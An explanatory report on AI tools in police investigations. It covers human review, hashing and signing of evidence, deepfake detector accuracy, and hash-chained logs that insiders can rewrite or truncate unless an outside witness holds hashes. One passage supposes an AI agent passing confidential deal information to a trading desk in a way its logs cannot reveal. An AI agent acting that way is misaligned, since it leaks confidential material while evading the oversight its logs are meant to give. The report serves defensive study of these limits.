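# Human review of AI tools in police investigations, and the limits of automated detection of evidence tampering

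## What do AI tools do with police evidence, and where does a person come in?

Police forces in Britain, the United States and Germany use artificial intelligence to search, transcribe, match and summarise evidence. The software turns phone messages, video, interview recordings and case papers into something shorter: a transcript, a list of similar faces, a summary, or a flag that marks an item for a person's attention. Governments and vendors usually say that a person must review the result before anyone acts on it, an arrangement called "human in the loop".

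The reviewer has to deal with two kinds of failure. The software may misread or overlook a record in the file, such as a mumbled sentence on a recording, and a better model may fix that. The record that matters may also be missing from the file because nobody collected it or somebody deleted it, and then no analysis of the file will supply it.

Researchers led by Northumbria University found 70 AI tools across the criminal justice system of England and Wales. Of these, 27 were in use and around 34 were being trialled or piloted. Commercial vendors supply just over half of the tools.

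### Why police want the tools

Police use AI tools mostly because there is too much evidence to look through. A chief investigator for Californian prosecutors said in Route Fifty's *Prosecutors turn to AI for evidence management and analysis* (2025) that digital evidence now matters in almost every case. Max Dorsey, a South Carolina sheriff, said in The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence* that it is not unusual for a phone to hold a terabyte of data. The backlog predates the current tools. *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics in their investigations* (2022), by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported that over 25,000 devices were awaiting examination.

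In June 2026 the UK government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing. The announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, describes a kidnapping case with 800 hours of footage. One officer watching at normal speed for eight hours a day would need a hundred working days to get through it. With AI the review took three hours, and an early guilty plea followed. The announcement does not say how much of the footage an officer then watched, or whether anyone searched it for material that helped the defence.

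Speed can help an accused person too. Raymond Tierney, the district attorney of Suffolk County, New York, told state lawmakers about a man who had maintained his innocence in a shooting case. Investigators searched the evidence with AI-assisted tools and concluded that he had not committed the crime. Prosecutors dismissed the charges and the man left prison. WKBW, a Buffalo television station, reported the testimony but did not name the man or the software, or identify the evidence that cleared him, so an outsider can't tell how much the software contributed. Tierney was also defending police technology at the time. His account is still plausible, because evidence that clears someone can sit unread among evidence that convicts, and a faster search can find both if someone looks for both.

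### What goes in and what comes out

*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) sorts police tools by what they do to the material rather than by algorithm. Analysis tools extract or classify something in a record, such as the words in a recording. Synthesis tools combine data to predict or profile, and generation tools write new content from an instruction. The outputs are probabilistic, meaning that the model ranks possible answers by likelihood and can rank a wrong one first. These categories help a reviewer identify what to check an output against. An officer can check a transcript against one recording, but needs all the source material to check a summary for omissions.

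**Search and triage.** An officer loads the contents of a phone, or many hours of video, into the tool and types a query or picks a category. The tool returns a short list of messages, images or moments to open first. The officer's choice of query limits what they will see. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers gave The Record the example of an investigator who asks for a gun, a red sweatshirt and a blue car when the important evidence is something else.

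**Face matching** software compares a picture of one unknown face with a collection of known ones. It returns one or more candidates, often with a score for how alike the faces are. That score is not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. In a Florida theft case covered by Action News Jax's *JSO: AI 'not the only tool'*, the software returned an 85% match to a man whose timesheets later showed him at work in North Carolina.

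**Number-plate matching.** Roadside cameras photograph passing cars and store each plate with the time and place, and police can search these records. In WKBW's *NY lawmakers weigh new restrictions on license plate reader cameras*, Tierney describes a car stolen in December 2025 with a three-year-old in the back seat. The first hit came eight minutes after the theft and another about 40 minutes later, and from these police knew where to look. A hit places a plate on a road but doesn't identify the driver.

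**Transcription and report drafting.** Transcription tools turn audio into text. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter from a UK government whip to another member of the House of Lords, Katz (2026) estimates the saving from one such tool at 33,000 investigator hours, but gives no method. Other tools help officers draft reports. ReportAI, made by the American company Mark43, does this using dispatch records and body-camera footage, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*.

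Case-file summary tools accept nearly every kind of evidence, including phone extractions, doorbell video, payment records, social media and handwritten reports. TimePilot, the one Dorsey uses, answers typed questions about the whole collection. In a demonstration built on the Boston Marathon bombing, it listed steps that investigators should have taken and reasons why a suspect's travel was significant. This goes well beyond retrieval, because the software selects which facts to treat as important. Dorsey checks the source evidence before relying on an answer.

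*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 potential policing tasks for language models alone, and 17 risks from using them. Police can also connect tools, so that one transcribes an interview and another summarises the transcript. A wrong word in the transcript then becomes a wrong fact in the summary, and an officer who checks the summary against the transcript will miss the error because the two agree.

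### One case, from the street to the courtroom

An invented case shows where AI tools and human review fit into an investigation. At 21:40 on a Friday, someone robs a customer outside a corner shop in an English town. The shop has a camera over its door, and Constable Price, who answers the call, wears a body camera. Detective Constable Amin takes over the case, later arrests a local man, Owen Reed, and seizes his phone. Reed says he spent the evening asleep at a friend's flat.

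Some evidence is lost before any software is involved. The shop's recorder overwrites its footage every fourteen days. When Amin asks for the footage, the owner copies only the twenty minutes around the robbery onto a memory stick, probably without realising that nobody will ever see who was hanging about outside at nine o'clock. Price chooses when to start recording, and starts after the victim has given a first description. The shop recorder's clock runs six minutes fast, and nobody writes that down.

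The shop's system saves video in its own format, so a technician next converts the clip to an ordinary video file and chooses the settings. The new file is less sharp and has fewer frames. It then goes into the force's storage system, where a wrong case number could make it hard to find, a deletion schedule could remove it, and anyone with sufficient access could replace it. A manager decides who has that access and how long files stay.

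Amin now runs a still from the clip through face matching. The software returns six custody photographs with Reed's at the top. She has to decide whether the likeness is good enough to pursue, and whether anything else supports it. From here she is starting with a name and looking for reasons to suspect Reed, a reversal that the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson warned about in The Spokesman-Review. Amin decides that the victim's description fits, and arrests Reed.

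Amin asks for a copy of the past month's messages from the phone, without the online backup. Reed's friend sent a message on Friday night in an app that deletes messages after a day, so it is already gone. The transcription tool converts the voice notes to text, and Amin searches all the messages for words related to the robbery. The software flags a message from Saturday morning that reads "got the bag, on my way". It does not flag a voice note from 21:38 on Friday, because background music has garbled the transcript. In that note, the friend tells a group chat that Reed is asleep on the sofa.

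Amin opens the flagged message in the original phone data, reads the messages around it and finds that Reed was going to the gym, so she rejects the flag. People usually mean this step when they speak of human review. By this point, at least four other people have influenced what she can see.

The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) sets out how material then reaches court in England and Wales. A disclosure officer examines the material that police have kept, lists whatever is relevant but will not form part of the prosecution case, and certifies to the prosecutor that this has been done. For a serious offence such as robbery, the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to charge. The prosecutor must then disclose to the defence anything that might reasonably undermine the prosecution or assist the accused. Reed's voice note clearly qualifies, but if the officer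 lists only "phone download, 40,000 items", the prosecutor may never learn that the note exists. Material can also be lost in redaction, when someone chooses what to black out before the video leaves the office. WPXI reported that prosecutors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have been redacting video frame by frame, with review taking hundreds of hours in some cases. Finally, Reed's lawyer decides what to open, and the judge rules on anything the prosecution asks to withhold in the public interest.

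Several terms that lawyers and forensic examiners use are easier to define with Reed's case at hand.

*Integrity* means that a record has not changed since a stated moment. Suppose the technician computes a hash of the shop clip when it arrives. A hash is a short value that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. A matching hash at trial shows that the clip is the one that arrived, but it doesn't show what the owner left out.

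*Completeness* means that a collection contains every record it should. The copy of Reed's phone is incomplete because the friend's erased message is missing, even though every message still in it may have perfect integrity.

*Provenance* is where a record came from, how it was made and what has happened to it since. The clip's provenance includes the fast clock and the conversion. *Chain of custody* is a narrower term for the documented sequence of who held, moved or analysed the item, and when. If the memory stick spent a weekend in Amin's desk and nobody logged it, the chain has a gap, even if nobody touched the stick.

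A *false positive* is an item the software wrongly flagged, like the gym bag. A *false negative* is an item it should have flagged but didn't, like the voice note. The erased message is neither, because the software never received it. A better transcription model might well allow the software to flag the voice note, but Amin would have to look for the erased message on the friend's phone or ask the friend about it.

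*Tampering* means deliberately altering, hiding, fabricating or destroying evidence. If the shop owner had cut the clip short to protect a nephew, that would be tampering. The owner in fact thought twenty minutes was enough, so the missing footage is an ordinary loss, although the file on the memory stick would be the same in either case.

### Approving an output and monitoring a system

Amin approves or rejects individual outputs. Elsewhere in the force, a technical specialist may be monitoring the whole system's error rates and complaints, with the power to change a setting or switch it off. Official language tends to call both jobs "human oversight", though they catch different problems. The specialist might learn that the transcription tool fails on one noisy recording in five without ever hearing of Reed. Amin is reviewing Reed's file but has no way of knowing the failure rate.

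Investigators seem to want both users and technical experts to check AI tools. In a small study of one British agency, *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve investigators and concluded that the people using a tool should validate its output, while technical experts regularly oversee and monitor the system. *Human(s) in the loop(s)* (Brandner and Louban, 2024), which draws on interviews with German police, suggests why the two jobs are hard to merge. It found that investigators often know too little about how the systems work, while data analysts may know too little about the case to judge what a result means. Brandner and Louban prefer to speak of several humans in several loops, rather than one human in the loop.

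### Three reasons for wanting a person there

The most common argument for human review is that it improves accuracy, because a person may catch the tool's mistakes. This depends on how well people perform, and it may not hold for a given tool or reviewer. People tend to accept an automated system's output. Northumbria University also warns that they may stop checking as a tool nears perfect accuracy, which makes them more likely to miss its rare errors.

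A person is also needed because the law gives certain decisions to certain people. In England and Wales, the police may charge some less serious offences and the Crown Prosecution Service decides on the rest, as Taka and colleagues explain. In the Florida theft case, a judge had to find probable cause before signing the arrest warrant. Face matching would have no legal authority to charge Reed even if it never made a mistake.

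Accountability is a separate matter of who answers for the result afterwards. In its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the UK government asks forces to make clear who is accountable for a tool's performance and for how staff use its output. Chief officers decide whether to deploy a tool. Vendors may leave responsibility with the customer. A co-founder of Truleo, which sells evidence summaries to police, told The Record that it is up to the investigator how to use them.

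An officer's signature can satisfy one of these reasons for human review without satisfying another. If Amin approves a summary of Reed's phone without opening the phone data, an authorised officer has made the decision and the force knows whom to blame, but nobody has checked whether the summary is right. Northumbria's researchers found that the human in the loop often exists in name only. Even working out who is to blame may be hard without an audit trail, a stored record of who used the tool, what material they used it on, what it produced and what anyone changed afterwards. Mark43 keeps logs of AI-assisted activity. With such a log, Reed's lawyer could see which words Amin searched for and ask why they didn't include "asleep".

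## Can software tell that a record has been altered?

Automated systems can detect some tampering. If someone has computed a hash of a file, software can quickly show whether the file has changed since then. Software does much worse when there is no earlier measurement of the file. Some deceptions leave the file exactly as it would have been if everyone had been honest, so no analysis of the file can expose them.

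### Comparing a file with its earlier self

A hash function is the calculation that produces a hash. A toy version could replace each letter with its place in the alphabet and add up the numbers, so that "abc" becomes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If someone changes the text to "abd", the sum becomes 7 and the change shows. But "cab" also adds up to 6, so a forger could easily find another text with the same sum. Real hash functions scramble the data so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same hash.

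SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Its output for "abc" begins ba7816bf and ends f20015ad, according to *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3*, a list for checking software. Changing the c to a d produces an unrelated string, in which about fifteen out of sixteen characters differ. Changing one bit of a two-hour video has the same effect.

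Forensic examiners compute hashes at set points, following a routine described in *Data Integrity Within Computer Forensics* (2006), guidance from the American Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE). The examiner hashes the original data while copying it, hashes the finished copy to confirm that the two match, and hashes the copy again after working on it. If the values match, the copy is still the same as the original.

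A mismatch is harder to interpret. It shows that something changed, but a failing disk can cause that as well as a forger. Honest conversion also changes the hash, as when the technician in the invented robbery case converts the shop's video to an ordinary format. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), a guide from the American standards agency NIST, recommends keeping more than one copy, so that a good one can replace a corrupted one. It also suggests hashing a file in blocks, which limits how much of it a mismatch puts in doubt. If the police have only one copy, an examiner must judge whether the change was an accident from how they stored the file and who had access to it.

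A hash also protects a file only from the moment someone computes it. SWGDE's *Position on the Use of MD5 and SHA1 Hash Algorithms* states that anyone who wants to manipulate evidence undetected has to do it before the hashing. This assumes that the stored hash is safe. A person who can reach both the file and the hash can change the file, compute a new hash and overwrite the old one. Guttman and colleagues therefore advise sending the hash to a system outside the examiner's control, or printing it and storing the paper where the examiner can't get at it.

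Older hash functions are also vulnerable to attacks that produce two different files with the same hash. Researchers published a practical attack of this kind on MD5 in 2004 and one on SHA-1 in 2017. Neither attack lets a forger match the hash of a file that already exists. An officer who receives a genuine clip therefore can't use them to swap it, but the person who makes the evidence could prepare two versions, hand in one and substitute the other later. SWGDE still accepts the older functions for checking integrity but urges everyone to move to the newer ones, against which it knows of no successful attack.

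### Signing a recording when the camera makes it

A digital signature shows which key someone used to sign a file. A hash alone can't show this, because anyone can compute one. A camera that signs its recordings stores a secret number called a private key. It hashes each recording and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to make a new one. If a forger changes the recording, the signature no longer matches, and the forger can't sign a new hash without the private key.

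The main gain is an earlier starting point. The shop owner had the robbery clip for some time before the technician could hash it. Had the camera signed the video as it recorded, a change made in the shop would show up too. (Choosing which twenty minutes to export would not, if the recorder signed whatever the owner chose.)

The best-known standard for this comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program that follows the standard creates a signed record called a manifest, usually stored inside the file. The manifest contains a hash of the content and statements about it, such as when the device made the recording, what edits followed and whether AI produced any of it. An editing program can add its own signed record when someone changes the file. Software that later opens the file checks the signatures and hashes. If the signatures are valid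 and the hashes match, neither the content nor the statements have changed since the latest signing.

In C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, trust in the statements depends on the identity of the signer linked to the key. Time-stamps from a trusted service help show that the key was valid when the signer used it. C2PA acknowledges that a valid manifest doesn't show that the content is true, and that the history may be incomplete, for instance if someone cropped a picture with a program that doesn't support the standard. It also acknowledges that people can remove the manifest, although a hidden watermark may then lead back to a stored copy.

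An edit can also be honest. C2PA gives the example of a human rights group that receives footage of police violence, removes details that would identify the person who filmed it, and signs the result. The manifest records the change. A court would want to know what the edit was and who made it, and knowing only that the footage changed does little to establish either.

Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, which concerns evidence at the International Criminal Court, argues that a missing manifest should ordinarily not be treated as evidence for or against a recording's authenticity, because witnesses film on whatever phone they have. The same reasoning seems right for ordinary policing, since a shop recorder like the one in Reed's case may well not sign its recordings.

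### Looking for traces in the content

Without an earlier hash or signature, software can only examine the file itself. The easiest thing to check is the metadata, the information stored alongside the content, such as the date, the device and the last program to save the file. If a photograph supposedly came straight from a phone, its metadata should not name an editing program. But free tools can rewrite metadata, and messaging apps may remove it, as Dashti points out, so missing metadata usually has an innocent explanation.

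Editing can leave marks in the content as well. Someone who hides a bag by copying a patch of floor over it leaves two patches that match too closely. A face pasted in from another photograph may have been compressed a different number of times than the rest of the image. A cut in a sound recording can interrupt the steady background hum from mains electricity.

Each pixel on an image sensor responds to light slightly differently, so every camera leaves a faint, fixed pattern of noise on its pictures. An examiner can estimate the pattern by averaging many pictures from the camera, and then look for it in the disputed one. If the pattern is missing from only one rectangle, somebody may have pasted that rectangle in. The examiner needs the camera or many of its pictures, and heavy compression or resizing can erase the pattern. The method also cannot detect whether someone has removed whole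 frames from a video, because the remaining frames still carry the right pattern.

A deepfake is a recording or image that AI has generated or manipulated to pass for real. Developers train deepfake detectors on many real and fake examples, and the software learns for itself which features distinguish the two. It then gives each new file a score and flags the file if the score is above a threshold that the user sets.

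Nobody has to tell such a detector what to look for, so it may learn the wrong thing. If all the fakes in the training set are small files and all the real pictures are large ones, the detector can score well by measuring file size. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem with GenImage, a large collection of test images: later analysis showed that differences in compression and resolution had confounded its results. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

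### How detectors do on unfamiliar material

A fair test therefore uses material unlike the training data. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had reported as suspicious during 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service.

The usual score in such tests is the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 50%. One open-source video detector scored 96% on the data its developers had used and 63% on the new collection, and others did no better than guessing. The December 2024 versions of commercial tools did better, and the best of them classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because the people labelling the collection had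 used commercial detectors to settle some of the hard cases. *VendorBench-100* (2026) describes these accuracies as markedly lower than vendors' marketing claims.

The video detectors were about 17% less accurate when the manipulation affected something other than a face, such as an object or a location. After the researchers retrained them on part of the new material, this gap widened to about 35%. This matters for police work because somebody doctoring security footage is more likely to want to remove a bag or a person than to swap a face. The researchers also left out pictures and videos without realistic faces, so the collection can't show how well the detectors work on footage of an empty yard.

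A more recent test gave worse results. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and similar events. They gave the first frame of each clip, with a written description, to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fake continuations. They then saved every clip with the same type of compression and removed the sound, so that a detector couldn't tell real from fake by how the files were stored.

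Seven conventional detectors had earlier scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on public test sets. On the new clips, their average AUC was between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. At thresholds where each detector wrongly flagged 5% of real clips, the detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, while flagging 5% of clips at random would have caught 5%.

A police force can't avoid this problem by buying the detector that ranks first in a published league table. Six of the detectors had already been ranked on the same public test, and the correlation between that ranking and the new one was only 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general-purpose AI models in the new test, averaged 63.4% over real and fake clips when Liang and colleagues asked it for a simple verdict.

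In these short, silent clips, AI had generated everything after the first frame. Security footage with one altered corner is a different problem, and a detector tuned to a force's own cameras might do much better. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) took one of the weaker image detectors from Chandra's test and tuned its training settings more carefully, which raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%, about level with the best commercial product. Chandra and colleagues found that two video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from newer generators. Retraining on similar videos cut the gap to 5.4%, but the next generator may widen it again.

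### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags if tampering is rare. Suppose that a force holds 10,000 clips and that someone has altered 20 of them. The detector is right 95% of the time, on altered and genuine clips alike. It flags 19 of the 20 altered clips. It also flags 5% of the 9,980 genuine ones, which is 499. An officer now has 518 flags to work through, and only 19 of them are correct:

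19 ÷ (19 + 499) = 3.7%

Even with 95% accuracy, the software flags about 26 genuine clips for every altered one, so a flagged clip has only about a 4% chance of being altered. The officer who has to clear the genuine clips may be tempted to stop looking carefully well before the end. The software also fails to flag one altered clip.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on which clips are tested. If officers submit only clips they already have some reason to doubt, perhaps 2,000 of the 10,000 will be altered. The same detector then flags 1,900 altered and 400 genuine clips, so 83% of its flags are correct. A tool that is close to useless for screening everything in the store may therefore be quite useful for checking an item that is already under suspicion.

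If a second detector were also right 95% of the time, and made its mistakes independently of the first, the two would both flag 18 altered clips and about 25 genuine ones, so a joint flag would be correct 42% of the time. But their mistakes probably won't be independent, since both detectors are likely to misjudge the same grainy night-time recordings.

All of this assumes an accuracy that current detectors don't reach on unfamiliar video. In Liang and colleagues' test, the best average catch rate was 7.5% of fakes, with 5% of genuine videos falsely flagged. At those rates, the force would find one or two of its 20 altered clips among about 500 flags.

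False positives harm investigations. Police1, a trade site for police, describes how investigators in the Nancy Guthrie case had to work out whether AI had manipulated the communications they received, when every minute mattered. Flagging a genuine recording also helps anyone who wants a court to disbelieve it. Dashti calls this "synthetic doubt" and argues that a detector's positive result may justify a closer look but doesn't prove fabrication, and that a negative result doesn't prove authenticity.

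### When two histories leave the same file

Better detectors would ease all of these problems. They would not help with the following one.

An accountant who keeps a ledger as a plain text file could type a payment of 5,000 and leave it alone, or type 500 and add a zero the night before the police arrive. The two files would be identical, byte for byte. The computer stores a "last modified" date separately, but the accountant can reset it. When the police then hash the file, the hash can reveal only changes made after that point.

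Software that reads only the file gives the same answer for identical files, even if one has an honest history and the other a dishonest one. If the answer is yes or no, it is wrong in one of those cases. The software might instead estimate that 3% of such files have a dishonest history, and the estimate might be right, but it would report 3% in both cases.

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) makes this argument more formally for the logs of AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. A record can settle a yes-or-no question only if its contents determine the answer. In Janssen's example, one agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends a message to a trading desk, each with permission. If the log shows both actions but not whether anything from the documents went into the message, nobody can find that out from the log. Making the log tamper-proof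 won't add the missing fact.

Software can miss a fake because nobody has yet learned to spot how it differs from every genuine recording, and a better model may overcome that limit. If the file contains no such difference, more computing power or a cleverer model won't help, though another record might.

Changes made before the first hash or signature often fall under the limit of information, as the ledger did, and so does much of what an insider can do. Suppose a supervisor at Constable Price's station is allowed to replace files in the evidence store, for example to correct a bad upload. The supervisor swaps in an edited clip and updates the stored hash. If the edit left no trace, the store looks the same as if the edited clip had been there from the start. An access log may show that the supervisor opened the entry, but supervisors also do that for good reasons. Even linked logs, which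 make it hard to remove an entry unnoticed, record the action but not the motive. A copy of the original hash in another building would expose the swap, but not a change the supervisor made before anyone computed a hash.

Staged events are harder to detect because nobody alters the recording. For example, an officer could hide a packet of drugs in an alley, switch on a body camera and then find the packet. The recording would come from a real camera, with the right noise pattern and perhaps a valid signature made at the moment of capture. It would pass all the checks described above, and each check would be correct about what it measures.

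A variant involves sound. Chandra and colleagues cite the comedian Jordan Peele, whose imitation of Barack Obama's voice was real speech laid over a manipulated video. They regard it as impossible to tell a highly skilled impersonator from AI-generated audio when the words are implausible for the supposed speaker. That may be too strong, since software could yet find a trace that AI leaves in a voice. But even if software correctly identified a voice as human, the police would still not know whose it was.

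The easiest way to deceive investigators with a recording is to put a genuine one in a false context. For example, a witness might hand over a video of a fight from three years ago and say it happened last Friday. Police1 counts mislabelled material like this among "cheap fakes", which require no AI. A deepfake detector that labels this video genuine is correct, because the false claim is in the witness's statement and not in the file.

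### What the argument leaves open

This argument applies only when the file would be the same whether or not someone had tampered with it, so it does not show that tampering usually succeeds. Most people who doctor evidence leave traces, such as the name of an editing program in the metadata or a shadow that falls the wrong way. Better software will find more of these traces.

A better model will also find more contradictions, because police usually hold more than one record. The accountant's altered ledger may look perfect, but the bank's records still show a transfer of 500. A forger who changes one record has to make it agree with all the others, including some they have never seen. Computers can easily compare thousands of entries, which is tedious for a person, so better models will probably help most with this task.

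Software can find a contradiction between two records without being able to explain it. The clock on the shop's recorder ran six minutes fast, so the clip shows the robbery at 21:46. If the victim rang the police at 21:43, software that compares the two records will correctly flag that the call is timed before the robbery. It can't determine from those two times alone whether someone tampered with the clip or the clock was set wrong.

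Sharing a video can also remove the information software needs to detect an edit. Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to clips as people share them on social media. Detectors trained specially for AI video caught 46.0% of the fakes before the simulation and 1.4% after the harshest version of it. A better detector might recover some of that loss, but if compression removes the only trace of an edit, no later software can restore it. An officer who accepts a video through a messaging app when the original is still on the witness's phone may therefore receive a copy in which no software can detect an edit.

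A person who examines only the file faces the same limit as the software. People can also perform poorly where skill matters. The reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as fake, but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones. For 633 of the fakes, all five reviewers who judged the clip were fooled.

Unlike detection software, people can look for evidence outside the file. To decide which items in their collection were real, Chandra's team searched for the original source, compared each item with full-length versions and fact-checkers' reports, and examined it for signs of AI. They labelled an item "unknown" and left it out if neither the sources nor the item itself settled the matter. The detectors' accuracy figures therefore cover only cases that somebody had been able to resolve, often with help from outside the file, whereas an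 investigator cannot choose which cases to take on.

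## Can software tell that a record is missing?

Software can detect a missing record only if something else shows that the record should exist. An altered file may carry a trace of the change or fail to match an earlier hash, but a deleted file leaves nothing to examine. If a police evidence store should hold forty-one clips from a Friday night but holds forty, all forty can pass every integrity check.

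To detect the gap, software needs information from outside the collection about what the collection should contain. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for concluding "no" from a record that doesn't mention something: the record must be complete, and it must cover the whole question. In the paper's example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The official index of all the papers can settle this, but the top twenty search results are incomplete, and a complete index of only the main part of the conference doesn't cover the rest. Likewise, a complete list of calls from Owen Reed's phone can't show that he never rang the victim of the robbery, because he might have used another phone.

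### Where an expectation can come from

Serial numbers are the simplest way to tell that a record is missing. If Constable Price's body camera numbers its recordings and the store holds 411, 412 and 414, then 413 is missing. But if the last recording, 414, had disappeared instead, the remaining numbers would have no gap. Somebody would have to read the counter in the camera or know how many recordings there should be. *CVM-Store* (2026), which describes secure storage for computers rented in the cloud, addresses this by storing the first and last numbers in a log together with the number of entries, so removing entries from either end causes a mismatch. A missing number can still have an innocent cause, such as a recording that failed to start but used up a number.

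Regular status signals can help establish whether a recording ever existed. A camera might report to a server every minute, including whether it is recording. If it reported "recording" from 21:50 to 22:05 and the store has no video for that period, a file has probably gone missing. If it reported "on, not recording", Price never pressed the button. If the signals stopped, the battery may have died, the camera may have lost its connection or someone may have switched it off. The server can't tell which of these happened, but it can show exactly when the signals stopped.

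A call or message usually leaves a record with more than one party. Someone who deletes a message from their phone may not be able to delete it from the other person's, and the phone company may have a record that a call took place. Software can easily compare two records once the police have both. The second record can also have gaps, as the Danish police found with phone records. In Reed's case, the friend's copy of the erased message is probably gone too, so the friend's memory may be all that is left.

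A police force could use software to compare its dispatch log with its list of body-camera recordings. If the log shows that Price reached the shop at 21:52 and stayed for forty minutes, the software can look for a video from Price's camera covering that time and flag the incident if there isn't one. It can check every incident every night, which no supervisor would have time to do. It would still miss encounters that were never logged, such as when an officer stops someone in the street without telling the control room.

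In each of these comparisons, software flags a mismatch and a person must find out why it arose. Most explanations will probably be ordinary. A record can also disappear without the suspect or the police being involved. Dashti points out, for example, that social media platforms may remove footage of atrocities under their own rules before any investigator has saved it.

The comparison depends on the two sources being independent. If the supervisor who deletes a video can also edit the dispatch log, they can make the two agree. A simple count, which doesn't require artificial intelligence, can still catch many accidental losses. If the phone extraction produced 40,000 items and the search tool loaded 39,650, then 350 items were lost in between.

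### A log with six entries

Software can use an evidence store's own log to tell which records should exist, as long as nobody can shorten the log without being noticed. A common safeguard is to include in each entry the hash of the previous entry. The log below does this with invented hashes, shortened to two characters.

| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
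| 1 | Price uploads a body-camera video | none | 7c |
| 2 | Detective Constable Amin opens it | 7c | 2f |
| 3 | A technician makes a copy | 2f | 91 |
| 4 | A supervisor replaces the video | 91 | d4 |
| 5 | Amin exports the video for the prosecutor | d4 | 58 |
| 6 | The supervisor deletes a second video | 58 | e3 |

The software computes each entry's hash, shown in the last column, from the rest of the entry, including the hash copied from the previous entry. Any change to an entry therefore changes its hash, which no longer matches the copy in the next entry.

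Suppose the supervisor removes entry 4, so that entry 5 now follows entry 3. Entry 5 contains d4, but when the software recomputes the hash of entry 3, it gets 91. The values don't match, so the software can report that the chain is broken and where.

A supervisor with enough access can repair the chain. Changing d4 to 91 in entry 5 gives that entry a new hash, say b6. Entry 6 still contains 58, so the supervisor changes that to b6, which gives entry 6 a new hash, say 0a. The log now has five entries and every link is correct. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genome design for dangerous uses, acknowledges that whoever controls both the system's log and the program that checks it can rewrite the chain from any point. Computing the hashes with a secret key stops someone who can edit the log but doesn't have the key.

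Removing entries 5 and 6 is easier because no repair is needed. Entry 4 contains nothing about what came after it, so the first four entries form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* gives the general rule that every opening part of a valid chain is itself valid, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. The secret key doesn't help here either, since the remaining entries already have the right hashes.

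As with a single file, the remedy is to keep the latest hash somewhere else. If the store had sent "six entries, latest hash e3" to a computer at the courthouse that evening, neither the four-entry log, which ends in d4, nor the repaired five-entry log, which ends in 0a, would match.

*Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains that a computer may lose or damage its most recent log entries when it fails, so an attacker can delete those entries and then cause a crash to make the loss look accidental. One earlier system tries to prevent this by encrypting the entries and storing them in a random order, so that the attacker cannot tell which are the latest.

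None of this helps with an event that was never logged. If the supervisor watches the video over Amin's shoulder, or borrows the memory stick from her desk drawer, the log has the same six entries as if nothing had happened. The chain is still valid and the hash at the courthouse still matches. No analysis of the log can reveal the difference, as with the files that look the same whether or not someone tampered with them. Janssen similarly cautions that AI agents' logs can contain everything needed to answer a legal question and still be incomplete or selective.

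### Lodging the log with an outsider

An append-only log lets people add entries but not remove them unnoticed. Someone who controls the computer can usually still delete an entry. Detection depends on outsiders, often called witnesses, who hold earlier hashes of the log and can check that the current log still contains everything it did before.

The idea of an outside record-keeper is fairly old. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* describes earlier systems in which a digital notary placed documents in a hash chain so anyone could later establish which came first. A simple chain becomes slow to check as it grows, because the checker has to work through every link. Later designs arrange the hashes as a tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, called the root, remains. In a log of a million entries, about twenty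 hashes are enough to show that an entry belongs under the root.

*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) applies such a tree to small connected devices. It proposes depositing past roots along with the number of entries at the time, so that a deletion is exposed if a later tree has fewer entries. In *Accountability of Things* (2023), a device sends one hash per log to a trusted outsider and can give its users receipts for their entries. With a receipt for entry 5, Amin could prove that she exported the video even if the entry later vanished.

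The more often the store sends a hash to the witness, the less time someone has to delete a new entry without detection. If the store sends a hash only at midnight, an entry that someone makes at two o'clock and deletes at three never affects any hash the witness receives. Sending one every minute cuts the opportunity to less than a minute and requires very little data, because a hash is tiny.

A court or an inspectorate is a better witness than another office under the same chief constable. Several witnesses should compare what they have received, in case the force has shown them different logs. A product can have a chained log but no witness. *BioFirewall*, for instance, lets users lodge hashes with a second party but doesn't run such a service itself. A force that buys a "tamper-evident" evidence store should therefore ask who holds the latest hash, because if it is the store's own administrator,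 removing the last entries will leave no sign.

### Asking a language model what has been removed

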